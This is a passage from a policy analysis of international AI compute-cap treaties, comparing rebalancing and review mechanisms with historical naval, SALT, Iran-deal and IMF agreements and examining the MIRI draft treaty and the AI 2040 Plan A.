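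Five years may be too long for the follower to wait, so a treaty could instead adjust compute limits as soon as algorithms improve. Suppose it sets each state's compute in inverse proportion to its measured efficiency. A state that reports a 10% improvement loses about 9% of its compute and can run no more AI researchers than before. If it hides the improvement, it keeps the compute and can use the better methods in private. Open research would bring a state no advantage, which some advocates of a slowdown might welcome, but states would have more reason to do research in secret.

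Rebalancing would give both sides a reason to look weaker than they are. They could hold back their best models until after a review or submit badly configured ones for testing. So rebalancing reduces the commitment problem but brings back another obstacle that Fearon identified in 1995, private information and incentives to misrepresent it. Offsetting only half of a measured difference would weaken the incentive to hide progress but leave the other half in place.

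The leader also has a reason to refuse any change. When the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles considered arms control with the Soviet Union in 1955, he expected the Soviet economy to falter first, and he called America's greater military potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". A state that expects its AI lead to grow can reason the same way. If the old quotas stay in force when a review fails, the leader can keep them by refusing to agree to new ones. If the whole treaty lapses unless the parties agree on new quotas, the leader would lose something by refusing too, but the follower then takes on the risks of an expiry date.

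By Powell's reasoning, a leader will give up only so much, even if it promised more in advance. Suppose again that r is 1 and that fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake. After two years, the leader's chance of winning is 55%, so it could expect 49.5% from fighting and would accept an even division. After ten years, its chance is 65.3%, and it would refuse anything below about 59%. A promise to return to an even division stops being credible here after about 2.4 years. Small corrections along the way are therefore more credible than a large one at the end. The limit may be stricter than this, because each correction also weakens the leader's position in the next review.

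### A fixed formula or a negotiated review

Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models when states should plan to renegotiate an agreement. In the model, states do not know how the agreement will divide its benefits, but they learn from experience. The greater this uncertainty, the more likely they are to want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause, makes them less likely to want this, because it hides the agreement's real effects and makes a review less useful.

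A compute cap has plenty of both. Estimates of r with fixed hardware range from 0.5 to 2, so it is uncertain how the benefits will be divided. But measurements of AI capability are also noisy. Suppose reviewers can measure the ratio of the two states' efficiencies with a typical error of 10%, and must decide whether r is 0.8 or 1. After two years, the expected ratios are 1.09 and 1.11, so the reviewers would be wrong about 45% of the time. They would still be wrong 29% of the time after five years and 6% after ten. A leader's promise to correct the gap is most credible in the early years, when reviewers are least able to tell how fast it is growing.

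*When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) found strong support for the view that governments renegotiate bilateral investment treaties after learning about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. In these treaties, two countries agree to protect each other's investors. A bad deal may be much harder to correct under a compute cap, because the cap could make one party more able to attack the other, which an investment treaty rarely does.

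A formula fixed in advance avoids repeated bargaining. The parties settle the rule once, possibly before they know which of them it will favour, and neither can delay each adjustment to win concessions on other issues. A leader that ignores the formula is breaking the treaty, which gives the follower a clear reason to stop complying, whereas a leader that rejects a proposal at a negotiated review is only bargaining hard. But a formula has to specify its measurements years ahead. Each state will then try to do badly on those tests, and a new kind of AI system may make them irrelevant.

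Negotiators at a review can replace a bad test and consider evidence that nobody anticipated, such as a sudden change in chip design. But they must also bargain again over who gives way, this time with a stronger leader and new opportunities to bluff. A treaty could combine the two methods by making small adjustments automatic and leaving negotiators to revise the tests.

The automatic part would need some tolerance for error. It could cut the leader's quota only when the leader's measured efficiency was more than 1.2 times the follower's. With the same 10% measurement error, this rule would trigger by mistake in about 3% of reviews if the two states were equally efficient, and would detect a true ratio of 1.31 about 80% of the time. The follower would usually have to accept a lead below the threshold, and both states would know exactly how large a lead they could build before the formula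 took any compute away.

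## Treaty histories of naval ratios, SALT I, the Iran deal and IMF quotas

Governments have tried short terms, expiry dates and scheduled reviews in agreements on battleships, nuclear missiles, uranium centrifuges and votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Owning battleships does not make it easier to invent better ones, so these cases reveal little about how fast a compute gap would grow. They are more useful for understanding how governments behave when the balance behind an agreement shifts, or when one of them expects it to.

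### Naval tonnage, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allows the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also limits new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start building capital ships for ten years.

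The treaty also restricted improvements to existing ships. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but in most cases it could not fit thicker side armour or bigger guns. A compute cap has no obvious equivalent, because it does not restrict algorithms.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its planners estimated that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 1.5 times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times as large at 60%, so by that estimate the ten-point difference would decide who won. No one has proposed a comparable threshold for compute, so it is hard to say whether a ratio of 110 to 100 is dangerous or trivial.

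In exchange for Japan's smaller quota, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands, according to Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. This would make it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet. The alternative was to race against the largest naval programme in American history. Japan took the smaller quota for much the same reason that *AI 2040* expects China to sign a deal. But Japan may have misjudged the alternative, since Congress might never have paid to finish the American ships.

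The drafters expected technology to change. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference once the treaty had been in force for eight years (in 1931) to consider amendments in view of "possible technical and scientific developments". Any amendment would need every party's agreement.

Navies moved much faster than that, mostly in the kinds of ship that the treaty limited loosely or not at all. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, and the dispute became so heated that negotiators gave up on limiting the total. Navies then made cruisers of the maximum size their standard design. The treaty did limit the total for aircraft carriers, but it classed all existing carriers as experimental, so navies could replace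 them at any age. This allowance was sensible for a new technology, and carriers later became more important than battleships.

Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty froze battleship construction yet made the US Navy stronger by 1941. Dingman likewise thinks the treaties and tight budgets together pushed American officers to rethink carriers and submarines, while Japanese admirals fixated on the ratio and wasted money on enormous battleships. The effect of the treaty is hard to separate from that of the budgets. An earlier historian, Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, believed the US Navy would have been better prepared if the United States had signed none of the naval treaties.

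A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, and the powers tried again in London in January 1930. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the Japanese cabinet had resolved to demand 70% of American tonnage in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines) combined, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The next table shows what Japan obtained, with tonnages from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The first row gives the 1922 figures for comparison.

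| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All auxiliary ships | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan came within a quarter of a percentage point of its overall target and won equality in submarines, but with a third less tonnage than it had requested. It did not get 70% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential in battle.

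To soften this, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers. It would have fifteen in 1935 and could then complete one more each year, which would reduce Japan's share from 72% in 1935 to 68% in 1936, 64% in 1937 and 60% in 1938. The treaty scheduled the next conference for 1935, when Japan's position would be at its best and about to get worse. Bargaining theory suggests this is a bad moment to ask a state to renew on the same terms. There is no direct evidence that the timetable decided Japan's policy, but a compute treaty could easily avoid scheduling its renewal talks at such a moment.

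The London treaty also contained an automatic adjustment. If a country outside the limits built ships that threatened one of the three powers, that power could increase its own tonnage after explaining why, and the other two could increase theirs in proportion, so the total could rise while the ratios stayed the same. A compute cap between two states might need a similar provision in case a third state built large data centres.

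Governments worried that accepting a ratio would make it permanent. When France ratified the Washington treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other types of ship. France's concern was reasonable, because in 1927 the United States tried to extend the battleship ratio to auxiliary ships. The later London treaty stated that none of its terms would prejudice any country's position in 1935.

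In Tokyo, the concession on heavy cruisers set off a political crisis. Kanji Katō, the chief of the naval staff, opposed the treaty, and its critics accused the government of usurping the emperor's authority over the armed forces. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi prevailed, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of his wounds months afterward. Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

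Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, told the American government that Japan wanted to end the whole system of ratios (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The secretary of state, Hull, replied that nations with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The formal notice, printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), set the treaty to end on 31 December 1936. Under the treaty's rules, one country's withdrawal ended it for all five.

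Hull hoped that governments would use the two years to negotiate. They met in London, but the Americans and British refused Japan's demand for parity, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. Both sides also used the time to prepare. The Japanese navy began studying a battleship far above the 35,000-ton limit in 1934, and in November 1937 it started building the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships, to be built over eight years. The long notice period gave everyone a date to plan for, though it did not cause these preparations.

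The 5:5:3 ratio was only one cause of the treaty's collapse. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Dingman adds that governments wanted to save money on warships in the 1920s, but by the mid-1930s had found that spending on them could revive their economies. The ratio did give the treaty's opponents in Japan a simple number to attack, and they attacked it even though the battleship ratio stayed close to 5:3 throughout. A smaller quota can therefore become intolerable even if the disadvantage doesn't compound, because governments come to treat the quota as a measure of status.

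Naval quotas also differ from compute quotas because navies often left theirs unfilled. Under President Coolidge, Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers in the 1920s but paid for only two. AI companies would probably use their whole quota from the first day, so a company with a larger quota would immediately have more compute in use.

### Missile launchers, 1972 to 1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles and lasted five years. When the US State Department submitted both to the president, it called the Interim Agreement "limited in scope and time", pending a fuller treaty. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as essentially a holding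 action, whose terms were not to prejudice the terms of the later treaty.

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1.38 times as many missile launchers as the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States could also have up to 710 missile tubes on submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, tubes beyond the first 656 and 740, respectively, had to replace older launchers one for one, so the totals stayed at 1,710 and 2,358.

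American negotiators could accept this partly because the agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had far more. The United States was also ahead in multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several places and which the agreement didn't limit. It may be too late to ban a technology once one side has it. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* traces the omission of MIRVs to a delay in starting the talks, from the autumn of 1968 to late 1969. During that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

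By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. If each remaining missile counts as one warhead, its 1,710 launchers could deliver roughly 7,300 warheads, or 4.3 per launcher. A Soviet force at its own limit of 2,358 launchers, with one warhead per missile, could deliver 2,358. The United States would then have about three times as many warheads, even though the Soviet Union would have 1.38 times as many launchers. The treaty limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each. An AI compute cap would similarly limit compute but not algorithmic efficiency, and in the growth models a state's AI workforce is the product of the two.

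The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s and in one respect gained more from them than the United States, which had invented them, because Soviet missiles were larger and could each carry more. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it let the Soviet Union keep the 308 heavy launchers it already had or was building. With ten warheads on each, those launchers alone could carry 3,080, compared with about 2,150 on all American land-based missiles. Under a compute cap, a follower might similarly gain more from a new training method than its inventor if the method happened to suit the follower's chips, or if the follower had more of the data the method needed.

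The US Senate had already objected to the unequal numbers. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it also asked the president, in an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of such a treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. SALT II, signed in June 1979, also set equal totals.

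Of the four cases, SALT I is the clearest example of a short term working as its supporters hope. The parties signed an unequal deal quickly, one of them asked for equality next time, and the other agreed. But the replacement took seven years to negotiate, and the Interim Agreement lasted only five, expiring in October 1977. Each government then announced that it would keep to the old limits while they talked. The Senate never ratified SALT II, whose prospects ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. If a compute treaty had a two-year term and its successor also took seven years to negotiate, informal promises would have to hold for five years.

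The episode also suggests that legislators judge a treaty by its most visible number. Senators complained of a 38% Soviet advantage in launchers while the United States was on its way to a threefold advantage in missile warheads. Jackson worried that larger Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads, and they did. Even so, Chinese leaders might reject a cap of 100 units of compute against 110 for much the same reason, whatever the quality of their algorithms.

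Extra warheads eventually add little. Once both countries could destroy each other even after a surprise attack, either could tolerate a large difference in numbers. Nobody knows whether AI capability has a similar plateau. Satellites could also count missile silos, but they can't measure algorithmic efficiency. The Soviet Union knew roughly how far behind it was in MIRVs, partly because radar can detect a rival's missile tests.

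### Iran's centrifuges, 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the argument was about centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope used in reactors and bombs.

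The limits ended on different dates. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* explains that the nuclear commitments ran from Implementation Day in January 2016, while the United Nations dates ran from Adoption Day, three months earlier. Under the text published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2015), the Security Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue ten years after Adoption Day.

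| What would end or ease | Planned date |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on missiles | October 2023 |
| Ban on larger tests of the two best centrifuge models | July 2024 |
| Security Council's special treatment of Iran's programme | October 2025 |
| Main limit on the number and type of centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 |
| Limits on the level of enrichment and the stock of enriched uranium | January 2031 |
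| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore | January 2041 |

Under the Iran deal, Iran could continue limited research on better centrifuges. For ten years it could test only four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers, and could not keep the enriched product. After eight and a half years it could test up to 30 machines of each of the two best models. The European External Action Service's *Annex 5 Implementation Plan* lists eleven paragraphs on centrifuge research among the measures Iran had to carry out.

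Research mattered because it could shorten breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration put this at two to three months before the deal and said the limits would extend it to at least a year. The limits allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1. One of its better models, the IR-6, enriches uranium roughly six times as fast. With everything else unchanged, replacing the 5,060 IR-1s with as many IR-6s would cut a one-year breakout time to about two months. The deal prevented this by specifying the model as well as the number, much as a compute cap can count H100-equivalents instead of chips.

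Critics focused on what would happen as the limits ended. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* objected that the restrictions were temporary, and that Iran could develop a large-scale enrichment programme after ten years. President Obama said in an April 2015 interview that after about 13 years, with advanced centrifuges, the breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero. He argued that without the deal Iran would reach that point much sooner. Both sides expected the same technical progress but disagreed mainly about what Iran would do without a deal and whether the world would be better prepared in 2030.

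Two years after the agreement, Iran was largely keeping to the main restrictions, though it pressed against some limits and exceeded others, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States. He called the deal's sunset provisions unacceptable and also objected that it didn't cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. It installed advanced centrifuges, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In February 2023 a senior American defence official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

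Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started a procedure to restore the earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions took effect in late September, three weeks before the Security Council's involvement was due to end. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and treated the resolution behind the deal as having expired on 18 October.

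The Iran deal broke down before its expiry dates could be properly tested. Breakout time fell to days almost three years before the main limit on centrifuges was due to end, because the United States had left and Iran had stopped complying. However, the dates had probably already weakened the deal somewhat by 2018. A government that believes an agreement will leave its rival stronger in ten years can cite that as a reason to leave now. A compute cap with a sunset clause would be open to the same argument.

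Ending the Iran deal's limits in stages was a good idea, and nothing that happened refutes it. Under the deal, Iran could have begun running more and better centrifuges in January 2026, but the limits on its uranium stock would have kept the breakout time from collapsing at once. Ending all the limits on one date would have created a larger jump in capability. The decision to permit research is harder to judge. It kept Iranian engineers working on advanced centrifuges, which probably helped them install those centrifuges quickly after 2019. But a total ban on research might have prevented any deal.

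The Iran deal is an imperfect comparison for a compute cap because it limited only one party's technology. The other parties offered trade and money in return, not limits on their own programmes, so the deal set no ratio between rivals. Enriched uranium also has a fairly clear danger point, because inspectors can calculate how much a bomb requires, while there is no agreed point at which an AI lead becomes decisive.

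### IMF quotas since 2010

The IMF lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each member has a quota that determines how much money it provides, most of its voting power and, normally, how much it can borrow. The quotas are supposed to reflect members' weight in the world economy, which changes, so the IMF's founding treaty requires a general review at least every five years. Any change in quotas needs 85% of the total votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change on its own.

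In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform to double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of the total towards emerging and developing economies. China's share would rise to 6.4%, making it the third-largest member. The governors wanted the reform to take effect by October 2012. But they had tied it to an amendment on the IMF's executive board, which also needed 85% of the votes, and the US Congress did not give its approval until December 2015. The reform took effect in January 2016.

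China's economy had kept growing in the meantime. The table compares its quota with its share of world output at market exchange rates.

| Date | China's share of world output | China's share of IMF quotas | Quota share divided by output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, when governors approved the reform | 9% | 3.7% | 0.4 |
| 2015, just before it took effect | 15% | 4.0% | 0.3 |
| 2016, after it took effect | 15% | 6.4% | 0.4 |
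| 2023, when the latest review ended | 17% | 6.4% | 0.4 |

When the reform took effect, China was about as under-represented relative to its output as it had been when the governors approved the reform. This comparison is approximate, because the IMF's formula also counts trade and other factors, but the delay clearly cancelled most of China's gain.

The next review ended in February 2020 with no increase, more than nine years after the 2010 decision. The latest, which ended in December 2023, approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, so no member's share would change. Japan still has a slightly larger quota than China, although China's economy is about four times the size. As of October 2025, the increase had not taken effect because too few members had completed their approvals. The governors had also asked for proposals on how to realign the shares, and the next review is due by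 the end of 2028.

Scheduled reviews moved the quotas towards economic weight, but late and in a single large step. The 2010 reform reduced the United States' share of the votes by only about a quarter of a percentage point, leaving it above the 15% it needed for a veto. A compute treaty that required both states to approve each revision would give the leader the same veto. Research might also change the balance much faster than five years of Chinese growth did.

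IMF reviews also rebalance in the wrong direction for a compute cap, because they are supposed to give larger quotas to members whose economies have grown. A compute treaty that copied this rule would give more compute to the state whose AI had improved most, which would widen the gap. Narrowing the gap would require taking compute away from the leader, which is harder to ask for.

Waiting for a larger quota would also do a state more harm under a compute cap than at the IMF. China's output nearly tripled in dollar terms between 2010 and 2023 despite its small IMF quota, and China helped found new development banks in which it had more influence. A state with too small a compute quota could not make up for it through similar growth while it obeyed the cap.

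### The default when a review fails

The agreements differed in what would happen if the parties could not agree on new terms, and this seems to have mattered more than how often they met. At the IMF, the old quotas continue, so members that benefit from them can delay without breaking any rule, and the IMF survives failed reviews. Under the naval treaties and the Interim Agreement, the limits ended. This gave the dissatisfied state bargaining power, because Japan could destroy the system by leaving and Congress could threaten to reject the next treaty.

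The United States and Soviet Union agreed on equality partly because both still feared an unlimited arms race. By 1935 the Japanese navy no longer feared one enough to accept less than parity, and neither the Americans nor the British were willing to offer parity to prevent one. A treaty that expires unless renewed is safer when both states expect to lose from a race, but states that expect this when they sign may no longer expect it five years later.

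A third possibility is to let the quotas lapse in stages, as the Iran deal (JCPOA) did with its limits. The governments in that deal did not have to renegotiate each step, so they avoided the repeated bargaining that delayed the IMF's reforms. But they also had no scheduled time to revise a limit if Iranian research went faster than expected.

The stronger party in these cases never agreed to a smaller quota than its rival's to undo a lead it had already gained. In 1922 Britain, which had the world's largest navy, accepted parity with the United States. The Soviet Union gave up its larger launcher allowance for equal totals. The United States delayed three cruisers. Reversing compute quotas from 110:100 to 100:110 to close a gap in algorithms would therefore require the leader to concede more than any of these governments did.

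Four cases are too few to estimate the odds that a compute cap would be renewed, and they are not a random sample. All four are famous and well documented, and each illustrates one of the proposed remedies. Other agreements, such as arms treaties with equal limits from the start, might look more encouraging. The selection also leaves out negotiations that failed before anyone signed, where fear of a growing gap may have done most of its damage.

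We also cannot isolate the effect of a treaty's terms from these cases, because each treaty has only one history. Japan would probably have left the naval system after its change of policy in China even with a ratio of 70%, and a different American president might have stayed in the Iran deal with the same expiry dates.

The pace of AI progress is a further problem. The Washington treaty allowed eight years before its technical review, SALT II took seven years to negotiate, and the IMF needed more than five years to put an agreed change into effect. Those delays were tolerable because a battleship lasted twenty years and the Soviet Union was five years behind in MIRVs. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 2,200-fold in the seven years SALT II took.

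## How draft AI agreements handle a growing gap

The two most detailed plans for an AI agreement are meant to stop the gap from growing, so that nobody has to correct it every few years. One would ban most research that makes AI more capable, while the other would allow the research and make companies publish it.

### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues wrote the first plan, a full draft treaty, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members.

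The draft sets the same limits on individual training runs for every country. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using older models that took more compute to train, but cannot train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

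No article of the draft treaty divides compute between countries. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. If the United States had ten times China's compute when the treaty took effect, it could still run ten times as many copies of a permitted model.

The treaty would restrict research to keep that advantage from compounding. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The Executive Council could also limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. If these rules worked, the advantage could not grow through better algorithms or chip designs. It could still grow through economic gains, because the draft encourages the use of AI in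 medicine, science and industry.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on compute would soon fail without such restrictions. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run within the limit could produce an equally good model after one year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for runs of a fixed size, this would take about eleven years.

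A technical body would propose new limits as methods improved. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The old limits would then apply. If algorithms had improved despite the ban, those limits would allow more capable models than the parties intended, and a state that had benefited from the improvement would have little reason to vote for stricter ones.

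The members would also review the whole treaty every three years, though Scher and colleagues think the interval might need to be shorter. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 27-fold between reviews.

### A treaty without an end date

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt might last for decades, and they would end it when certain conditions are met, such as a long record of success in AI safety research. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

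A state could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or military attacks.

This rule is much harsher than the naval treaties, under which Japan gave two years' notice and spent that time preparing to build larger ships. A departing state that has lost its chips cannot quickly pull ahead when its obligations end. But the rule depends on a great power helping to dismantle its own AI industry, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal would be hard to prevent. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

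When leaving the agreement would hurt a dissatisfied state, that state also has a weaker bargaining position at the three-yearly reviews, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave. A follower that expected to fall behind might therefore refuse to sign unless it was confident that the research ban would work.

Scher and colleagues list as one of the plan's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But the treaty would not take away American chips or existing models, and China could not legally train a model as good as the best of them without better algorithms. The United States would mainly lose the ability to extend its lead. The existing lead might last for years, unless someone stole the models.

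### Whether inspectors could enforce the ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, from whistleblower rewards to automated code reviews. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a state could own the chips openly and would only have to hide how it used them.

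A secret discovery would be hard to use because researchers would eventually need a bigger cluster to check that it works at scale. Inspectors could check the code of every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a state from applying its secret research on most of its compute while the treaty lasted, but the state could save its discoveries and use them if the treaty collapsed.

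Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. This would no longer be enough once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need only compute. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

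Scher guesses informally that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose that r is 1, λ is 0.5, nobody copies, and efficiency would have tripled every year without the ban. If both states' effort falls to 10%, a state with 10% more compute than its rival would have algorithms 1.09 times as efficient after five years, compared with 1.31 times without the ban. If both states' effort falls to 1%, the ratio would be 1.03.

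Unequal compliance with a research ban would do much more damage than a small difference in quotas. If two states have equal compute, but one cuts its research to 1% and the other only to 10%, the second state's algorithms will be about 3.3 times as efficient as the first's after five years. The weaker state should therefore worry more about whether its rival is cheating than about a few percentage points of quota.

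The inspection rules in MIRI's draft would offer little reassurance. A short-notice inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country could still gather information with its satellites and spies. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

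A ban on better chips would be easier to enforce than one on better algorithms. Only a few companies make the software for designing advanced chips, and only a few can manufacture the chips. Inspectors could work with both groups, and could take finished chips apart to check for improvements.

### A common ceiling and published research

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, research continues under a deal between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling for several years at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI at that level to work on making more advanced AI safe.

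Everyone in the world can use the models developed under the ceiling. A state with more compute can therefore run more copies of a model, but it cannot legally build a smarter one. This limits the capability gap more directly than a quota does, provided inspectors can measure capability and neither state can hide its best systems.

According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, companies may still look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find. A body called the Consortium then decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. If the publication rule works, neither country can widen the gap by hoarding algorithmic discoveries.

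Plan A addresses the economic channel by confining AI-assisted growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander offers these zones as the answer to his example of one economy growing by 150% a year and another by 100%. Monitoring alone would not make the two economies grow at the same rate. A reader's comment on the announcement of *AI 2040* quotes a footnote about "severe limits on AI progress and robot production", which would slow growth in both countries, but the quoted text doesn't give each country's share. Rodriguez and Cox report that growth would still be very fast, with a doubling roughly every year, so the two rates could still differ widely.

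Plan A also redistributes compute. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's total, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to Forethought. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal (80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest). The American advantage over China in active compute falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1. This is the closest either plan comes to rebalancing, but Forethought gives only the resulting shares and describes no formula or review for adjusting them if one side pulled ahead.

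The plan sets a target date rather than an expiry date. Alexander wants the parties to achieve what they need within a decade or two, because he expects that an agreement merely to delay AI will collapse. He notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the last one expired in 2026. Another reason to move quickly is that each state might hide about 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme on those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

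### What the leader gives up by publishing

Requiring states to publish their discoveries would do more to remove an existing lead than to offset a slightly larger quota. Suppose a state must publish each discovery within a month, its rival can use it at once, and efficiency triples every year. An eight-month lead, which made the leader's algorithms 2.08 times as efficient as its rival's in the earlier example, would shrink to one month, making them 1.10 times as efficient. Without publication, the 10% compute edge would put the rival 2.8 months behind after five years, with an efficiency ratio of 1.31. Publication would also limit that ratio to 1.10.

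The publication deadline has to be short. A three-month deadline would not affect the 10% edge during those five years, because the lag would never reach three months. The deadline would also have to shorten if research accelerated. At eight times the original pace, one month of secrecy would be enough to produce a ratio of 2.08.

Sharing also speeds up progress on both sides. If states with 110 and 100 units of research compute build on all of each other's work, they progress as fast as one state with 210 units. With λ at 0.5, the leader would progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would alone. Plan A therefore needs its ceiling as well as its publication rule. But a company that must give its discoveries to competitors has less reason to pay for research, which might slow progress again.

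The publication rule would also need inspectors, because a company could publish minor improvements and keep the best ones secret. Scher proposes code reviews to enforce a ban, and these could also help inspectors check that training runs use only published methods.

Even MIRI's research ban might involve some sharing between countries. The draft's technical body would see the code for every run above 10²² FLOP and would have to pass everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments. But the draft requires protection against unauthorised disclosure of training data and does not give states access to each other's models, so it is hard to say how much the country that is behind would learn.

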